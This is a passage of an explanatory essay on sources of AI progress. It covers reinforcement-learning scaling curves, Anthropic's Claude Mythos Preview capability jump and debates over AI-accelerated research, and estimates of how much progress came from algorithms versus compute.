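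They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, every base answer compared all the pairs directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after training used binary search, a much faster method. The base model may well have been able to use these strategies too, since 16 samples can miss rare ones. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, shifting the probabilities of existing strategies can either broaden or narrow coverage.

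The evidence for new abilities is stronger in agent tasks, where a model acts over many rounds instead of writing a single answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a model did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But the Tsinghua base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake their trained versions, so KARL's base model might also overtake its trained version with more than sixteen.

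Studies of the networks' internal workings are also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning, called features. Training strengthened a core of features already in the base model, but 13 others were absent at first and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved arithmetic by changing which answers the model produced, without altering how it represented reasoning errors internally.

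The best-supported claims are that this training makes existing abilities more reliable, and that models can combine more reliable steps into solutions that were previously out of practical reach. Researchers disagree mainly about how often it also produces abilities the base model lacked entirely. Most of the published experiments can't settle that question for frontier models because they use far smaller ones.

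### Scaling reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only about 1/27 as much compute as pretraining, which left room for growth, and companies soon began to scale it up. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If increases of this size continue, reinforcement learning will soon become one of the main uses of training compute.

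Khatri and colleagues wanted to forecast the benefit of such increases, as developers already could for pretraining. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, they found that the share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the score before training, $R_C$ is the score after compute $C$, and $A$ is the highest score the method can reach. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. For the paper's best method, $B$ was about 2, so a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 10% of the possible gain and three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 90%. Most of the improvement therefore comes during the ninefold increase in compute between those two points, after which more training of the same kind adds little.

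When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the curve accurately predicted the next 50,000. This was only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-3 had to hold over a more than hundredfold increase.

Amodei describes steady gains from each doubling, which is consistent with this curve because its middle is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Cheng and colleagues derived both shapes as approximations from their simplified model. How well either shape predicted later results depended on the training data and the test.

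Different methods had different performance ceilings, and some that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. One of the largest effects came from a seemingly minor change in numerical precision. Training used one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and rounding made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues had both programs calculate the last layer more precisely, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Their final method combined only existing techniques.

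A stronger base model also raised the highest performance that reinforcement learning could reach. Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses only part of its network on each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the view that reinforcement learning becomes more valuable as pretrained models improve, though the two models differed in more than size.

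The curve predicts the average score on new problems of the same kind as those in training. It is much less informative about how the training affects the model's other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

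## Claude Mythos Preview (2026): a jump its maker credits to research

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Because of this ability, Anthropic did not put it on general sale and gave it only to a small group of partners, who used it to secure important software. The model was also well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best, in many other areas. Unlike DeepMind with Chinchilla and DeepSeek with R1, Anthropic has not published a detailed account of how it trained Mythos Preview, so outsiders have to infer the cause of the jump from test scores, prices and a few passages in the company's safety documents.

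### How Anthropic measured the jump

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company introduced its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score with item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form, the method predicts that model $m$ will score

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

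on benchmark $b$. $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is the same one that reward models use to turn a number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores, so no model has to take every test.

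Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then took the Claude models that had each set a new high and fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it. It divided the later slope by the earlier one, and repeated this with three breakpoints. The table shows the breakpoints with the lowest and highest ratios.

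| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratios differ so much because the later line is based on very few models. With the break at Opus 4.6, it covers only the two months before the announcement of Mythos Preview, so a single score largely determines the slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been about half as large.

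That score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. With $\alpha_b = 1$, one extra point of capability raises the predicted score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark that matches the model's level. On a benchmark four points below that level, the same gain raises the predicted score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which random variation can hide.

Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It reported that removing groups of benchmarks or models left the ratio relatively stable, but it also concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much.

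### People or AI, ideas or compute

Anthropic measured its pace of progress because its policy on dangerous capabilities sets a threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. An upward bend might have been a sign that this was happening. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were too sensitive.

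Anthropic's statement was about whether people or AI produced the advance, so it leaves open how much came from ideas and how much from compute. People could have made a discovery that worked only in a much larger training run, or solved the engineering problems that had made such a run impossible. The statement also covers only the gains Anthropic could identify, and the company did not publish what share of the jump those gains made up.

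Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, since crediting AI would have brought the model closer to the threshold. The conclusion is still plausible, because by a measure the company published later, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, when staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also wrote that it had given external reviewers more detail, and referred readers to its section on external testing. There it describes how METR, Epoch AI and other partners tested the model's capabilities, but doesn't specify who received the confidential detail, what they learned from it or whether they agreed with the attribution.

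### The case for a larger run

Before the release, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected Mythos to owe much of its strength to larger or better pretraining. He guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that it took around 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be in line with the industry's growth in compute but a big step for Anthropic. By Sam McCandlish's account, most of the company's 2026 models took less than a tenth of that, though Mythos Preview may be an exception.

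Prices also suggest a larger model. Mythos is a new tier above Opus. In June, Anthropic publicly released a model in this tier, Claude Fable 5, and charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8 according to Data Science Dojo. If the price reflects a model twice as large, and Anthropic also doubled the training text, training would have taken four times as much compute.

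But a company can charge more for a better model whatever it costs to run, and prices can fall without a change in the model's size. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut the price to 8 and 40 dollars in November for a model better than its predecessor.

A run of that size might explain the jump. Judging from Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, or roughly half a year of progress on the earlier trend. If Anthropic's compute had been growing fivefold a year, like the industry's, and accounted for half of its earlier progress, a run about five times as large as Opus 4.6's would explain the entire jump. If compute accounted for only a quarter, the run would have had to be nearly 30 times as large.

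The smaller Claude models provide some further evidence. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out in the two months after Mythos Preview, and both stayed on the old trend line. That would be expected if the jump depended on size, although Anthropic may have begun training them before it could apply the new research. By September, however, Opus 5 had slightly overtaken the first public Mythos model, so whatever made Mythos Preview strong had either become available to the smaller models or was no longer necessary. Anthropic could have achieved this with better methods, or by training Opus 5 on text written by a larger model, as DeepSeek did when it taught small models to imitate R1.

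GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a clearer case of progress without a larger training run. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI gained more by extending reasoning training on a smaller model than it would have from another very large pretraining run.

OpenAI then went back to scaling up with GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki attributes such models' intelligence mainly to pretraining, but pretraining can improve through better methods as well as more compute.

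### A single step or a faster pace

If AI had caused the jump by speeding up research, each new model should have sped up research further. Later system cards provide data to check this. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds data, so Mythos 5 appears twice in the table.

| System card | Model | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview (best version) | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 |
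| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The two gains between successive Mythos models add up to about five points in just under five months, or 12 points a year, which is no faster than the trend before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 interpreted the June result as the old trend line shifted upwards, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called the jump "a one-time event". But the scores' ranges are much wider than the differences between the models, so the scores alone can't rule out a moderately faster pace.

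METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

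The two accounts are more compatible than they look. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. So the recent period includes the Mythos jump. A single jump worth six extra months of progress would raise the average pace over a year by half, even if progress were no faster before or after it. METR also saw unreleased models, which might have improved faster than the public ones. Its view of late 2025 fits Anthropic's account, since much of the research behind Mythos Preview presumably took place then.

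METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is the best outside evidence against crediting everything to larger runs, because METR saw Anthropic's figures. But the finding covers a year of progress, and one unusually large run could still account for much of the April jump.

The dispute continued in November, when Anthropic again decided that its model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, very close to the doubling that the policy describes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

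Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore don't know how much compute Mythos Preview took, what the research advance was, or how much it would have improved a model the size of Opus 4.6. To separate the contributions of research and compute, someone would have to compare the old and new methods at equal compute, as the MIT study did for LSTMs and transformers. Anthropic may well have such results, since it tests promising ideas before using them in large runs. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the jump came mainly from new ideas, from more compute, or from an idea that needed the extra compute.

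METR found that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain about it too.

### When a model has the idea

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's involvement on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. No kind of task reached full autonomy.

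So Claude was judging its own contribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give independent evaluators access to check such figures.

Leading a task also doesn't require having a new idea. In June, Anthropic found that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. In the company's first weeks with Mythos Preview, some staff had credited the model with major discoveries of its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

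Models have nevertheless become better at the judgement involved. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an outside test reported by Anthropic, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test the same four. The project's creators considered them genuine insights, though they noted the task gave unusually quick and clear feedback. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little.

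Suppose a researcher asks Claude to reduce the compute used in training, and after 500 experiments it finds a change that saves a tenth. If nobody suggested the change and Claude recognised its value, it seems fair to call the idea Claude's, even though the researcher chose the goal and the measure of success, and Claude learned about training largely from papers people wrote.

The example counts as an invention on the ideas reading because a new method improved the model, whoever deserves credit for it. It also fits the no-insight reading because Anthropic got the idea by paying for compute to run Claude and its experiments. The more often this happens, the less sense it makes to treat ideas and compute as separate causes of progress.

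The company may also understand an idea from Claude less well than one from its own researchers. A researcher usually has some reason for trying a change, even if the reason turns out to be wrong. Claude can give a reason too, but staff who adopt many changes because they lower the loss may not check whether Claude's reasons are correct. People similarly adopted Shazeer's gated blocks without knowing why they worked.

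## Measuring how much came from algorithms

Outsiders can't tell how much of a single secret model's performance came from research and how much from compute, but several groups have tried to estimate the split for the field as a whole, using results from hundreds of models. To compare the gains from better methods with the gains from more compute, they first have to express both in the same unit.

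### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old training method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. In general, if the old method with compute $C$ does as well as the new method with compute $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$.

Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute a developer uses. If the developer uses 10²² FLOP for a run with the new method, the effective compute is 3 × 10²², the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. This assumes that the gain is still 3 in a run a hundred times larger. Much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress is about whether that assumption holds.

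Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind in 2020. They rebuilt well-known image-recognition networks and found how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed that the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. The compute needed to train a network that recognises 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months by its estimate, compared with 5.4 months for 84% and only 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88%. Very few networks had reached 88%, so the last estimate probably reflects the short period after a record, when other networks quickly match it with less compute.

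### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues wanted a similar estimate for language models over a longer period. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they had the size, the amount of training text and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They then fitted DeepMind's formula for loss with one addition, which lets parameters and tokens become more valuable every year:

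$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}e^{-gt} + B\,D^{-\beta}e^{-ht}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $t$ is the publication date, in years after a fixed starting date. The constants $g$ and $h$ are the yearly rates at which the two penalties shrink when model size and the amount of training text are held fixed. Ho and colleagues left out the loss of a perfect predictor because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

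A token becomes twice as valuable in a time of $T_D = (\beta/h)\ln 2$, and the same calculation for parameters gives $T_N$. Since compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, the two rates of progress add up:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

For example, if parameters became twice as valuable every 24 months and tokens every 12 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

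Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this progress amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. (Later papers often date the figure from 2012.) Compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%.

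They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. The table shows some of these comparisons, with the contributions of model size and data added together.

| Models compared | Larger models and more data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
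| LSTM (2016) and transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Recurrent network (2012) and GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Overall, Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithms' share was smaller in recent comparisons. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the study's leaders, told MIT CSAIL that algorithms had probably kept improving at a steady rate and looked less important only because compute had started to grow faster.

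The second row is surprising because the transformer was a new network design. But the quality of a model's algorithms depends only on its date in the formula, so the transformer gets credit for only two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues gave transformers a separate term, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. This term lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it can't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

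The total of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No two models in the data differ in efficiency by nearly that much, and Ho and colleagues doubt that modern methods would let a tiny model match a much larger one. The estimate also includes gains from better training text, which the formula can't separate from gains from better use of the same text. It leaves out post-training.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The formula behind these estimates treats all models from the same year as equally advanced, so it can count gains from better algorithms as gains from more compute and data.

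Suppose one company has excellent methods and trains on little text, while a competitor with poor methods trains on a lot, and their models reach the same loss. Fitting the formula to these results makes extra text appear to hardly help, which overstates how much of the year-to-year improvement came from better algorithms. If the company with the best methods also trains on the most text, the error is reversed, and some of the benefit of its methods is attributed to scale.

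Whitfill simulated progress at a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods tended to go with smaller datasets and 16.5% when they went with larger ones. The exact numbers depend on how much companies differ, which nobody knows.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate was too high. In controlled experiments with a fixed method, the exponent $\beta$ for training data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04, a difference they attributed to the sizes of the models in their dataset. Since the formula gives the rate of progress as $h/\beta$, an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate.

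A ninefold correction is probably too large. It would lengthen the halving time to more than six years and reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Transformers have a larger measured advantage over LSTMs than that, even in very small models. But Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 that the assumption that all companies are equally good is "clearly false", and called the objection potentially devastating.

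### Counting inventions one by one

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training models with both the old and new methods themselves. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several well-known inventions, using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Replacing the older activation function with SwiGLU, Shazeer's gated block, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44, and moving the step that keeps numbers in a stable range to the start of each block gave 1.87. New schedules for the size of training steps made less than a 5% difference. Together, all the refinements they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain.

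Most of the larger total came from two changes whose value grows with compute: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which they had tested at several scales, and DeepMind's correction of how to divide compute between model size and training text. For the compute budgets of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be compared using logarithms.

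| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total. Many discussions still quote the first preprint's total of 6,930. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't include, could explain much of the difference, but the 22,000 may also be too high.

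The estimate for the smallest category may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network on each token, with a gain of at most 2 times at any scale. Forethought cites two other studies in which that gain grows with compute. The gain is 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, so their estimates conflict.

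Gundlach and colleagues found that combining changes to a model produced a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. At the small scale they tested, the predicted gain from all the changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer was 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. For four refinements of the transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x.

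They compare this to a modern car with the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts. Suppose a network needs 1 unit of compute to reach some loss with two new components, 3 units with two old ones, and 2.5 with one of each. Putting either old component back into the new network multiplies the compute needed by 2.5, so multiplying the results of the two separate tests gives a total gain of 6.25, although the actual gain from replacing both old components is only a factor of 3.

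Papers that introduce an invention also tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it. Multiplying all the published gains together would therefore overestimate progress for two reasons.

### One invention that looks like yearly progress

A single invention that becomes more valuable with scale can look like a steady stream of inventions. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains how in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is 20 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 budgets, and 200 times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Everybody switches to transformers in 2018, and for the next seven years companies only train larger models, without improving the algorithms.

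Measured against LSTMs, the models of 2025 show ten times as much algorithmic progress as those of 2018, or growth of about 39% a year. But a developer who still has a 2018 budget will get the same model as in 2018.

Ho and colleagues' formula can produce this error because it gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. If transformers benefit more from extra compute than LSTMs did, the formula attributes the additional improvement to the passage of time. Ho and colleagues also tried letting the exponents change over time. Those versions fitted the data almost as well as their preferred one, so the data couldn't show which was right.

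Measured progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers.

The distinction matters most to people with small budgets. Using numbers from the first preprint, Forethought puts the total gain over LSTMs at 21,400 times with the compute of notable models in 2025, but only 155 times with 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the measured progress would not have happened if companies had stopped building larger models.

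This seems to favour the no-insight reading, since a rising budget produced gains that look like a series of discoveries. But the budget would not have produced them without the transformer. Byrnes estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain.

### At the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, came from compute, from progress shared by the whole field, and from the skill of the company that made it. For a model with a score of $y$, they estimated

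$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{remainder}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1 for a score of 73%. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold per year.

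Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The table breaks down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last. Scores corrected for lucky guesses rose from 30% to 85%.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
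| Difference between the companies | +0.3 |
| Other features of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than usual for an OpenAI model. But Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for some models whose developers kept it secret, and their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks too high. It is four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a much later model. If the true figure were a tenth as large, more compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which would still be the largest contribution. Compute also remained dominant when they left out the models with uncertain estimates.

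The choice of the last model also matters, because GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use to answer. When they added ten such models as a check, compute became less important at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Among all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores, and compute, date and company together left almost half of the differences unexplained. Some companies needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. So a small developer can gain a lot from better methods, even if the best model at any time is usually one of the largest.

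### Catching up

The efficiency gains are largest for models that match what an earlier model could already do. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of many levels on a broad capability index, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold reduction in compute each year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold.

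A small model can reach an existing level of performance with little compute by training on text that a larger model wrote. The estimate of algorithmic progress then counts the compute for the small model but not for the large one. Training this way is progress for anyone who wants to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, but it doesn't show that a company could have reached the frontier with so little.

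Fitting lines to a few record-setting models can also produce absurd results. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale before estimating progress. Its main method puts algorithmic progress at about 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families. The paper had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year.

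| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|
| Experiments on known inventions, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Statistics on the loss of 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4 times |
| Combined benchmark scores | 6 times |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | 10 times |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Ho's guess covers all of training, including post-training, and has an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. One reason to expect fast progress is that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which suggests 2 to 5 times a year. MIRI's author expects about 20 times for catching up over the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

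Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, and communication between them cuts the speed to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times faster, and they may call this algorithmic progress. But an outsider sees only more chips running at the same speed as before, and has already counted the whole improvement as growth in compute.

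### What GPT-2 costs now

The cost of matching an old model is easier to check than most of these estimates. According to Andrej Karpathy, training GPT-2 cost about 43,000 dollars in 2019. In 2026, his small open-source project nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for 73 dollars, in three hours on eight GPUs. The cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, halving about every nine months.

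Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses meant to test whether the total is plausible.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analysed an earlier replication, which Karpathy made in 2024 for 672 dollars. Gundlach estimates that hardware had become about 10 times cheaper and that the new run needed about 3 times less compute because it used better text and repeated it less. If the original run cost 43,000 to 50,000 dollars, this leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for engineering that got more useful work from each chip. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true contribution of this engineering might be close to nothing.

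The two breakdowns differ on hardware. If hardware had already become 10 times cheaper by 2024, everything else contributed a factor of at most 60 by 2026, rather than the factor of 100 that Byrnes's numbers imply.

Gundlach also studied a public competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, always on the same text. Judging by the record times, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. This is close to the factor of 1.58 a year implied by Gundlach and colleagues' experiments for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Some of the winning tricks work only at that model size, and contestants have tuned their entries to this one task.

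Progress at a fixed small size, with fixed data, is therefore much slower than most of the estimates in the table. Better data explains part of the difference, and an experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests it may explain a lot.

### Why the shares have no single answer

In economics, the Solow residual is the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital, and economists often treat it as technological progress. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in the same way, by assuming that

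$$\text{capability} = A \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. They then attribute to $A$ whatever growth $T$ doesn't explain.

Taking logarithms of this formula gives definite shares, such as the 58% for compute in Ho and colleagues' figures, only if a new method has the same gain at every scale. The transformer's gain varies with scale, and the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how this affects the shares. The table gives the loss and perplexity those curves predict for an LSTM and a modern transformer, each with a small and a large compute budget. The large budget is far beyond those in their experiments.

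| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | loss 5.26, perplexity 193 | loss 3.23, perplexity 25 |
| Transformer | loss 4.70, perplexity 110 | loss 2.68, perplexity 15 |

Suppose a field moves from the LSTM with the small budget to the transformer with the large one. Perplexity falls by 179 in total, whichever change comes first. If the transformer comes first, it lowers perplexity from 193 to 110 and gets 46% of the credit. If the larger budget comes first, the transformer lowers perplexity only from 25 to 15 and gets 6% of the credit.

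The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on the measure of performance. One can use loss instead of perplexity, or estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to do equally well and count the orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer trained with 10²² FLOP.

| Measure | Transformer's share if it comes first | Transformer's share if compute comes first |
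|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 46% | 6% |
| Loss | 22% | 22% |
| Compute an LSTM would need, in orders of magnitude | 12% | 37% |

Shapley values average the two orders, which gives the transformer between 22% and 26% of the credit on all three measures. The average is a rule for sharing credit, so although the results are close, they don't describe what would have happened without one of the causes.

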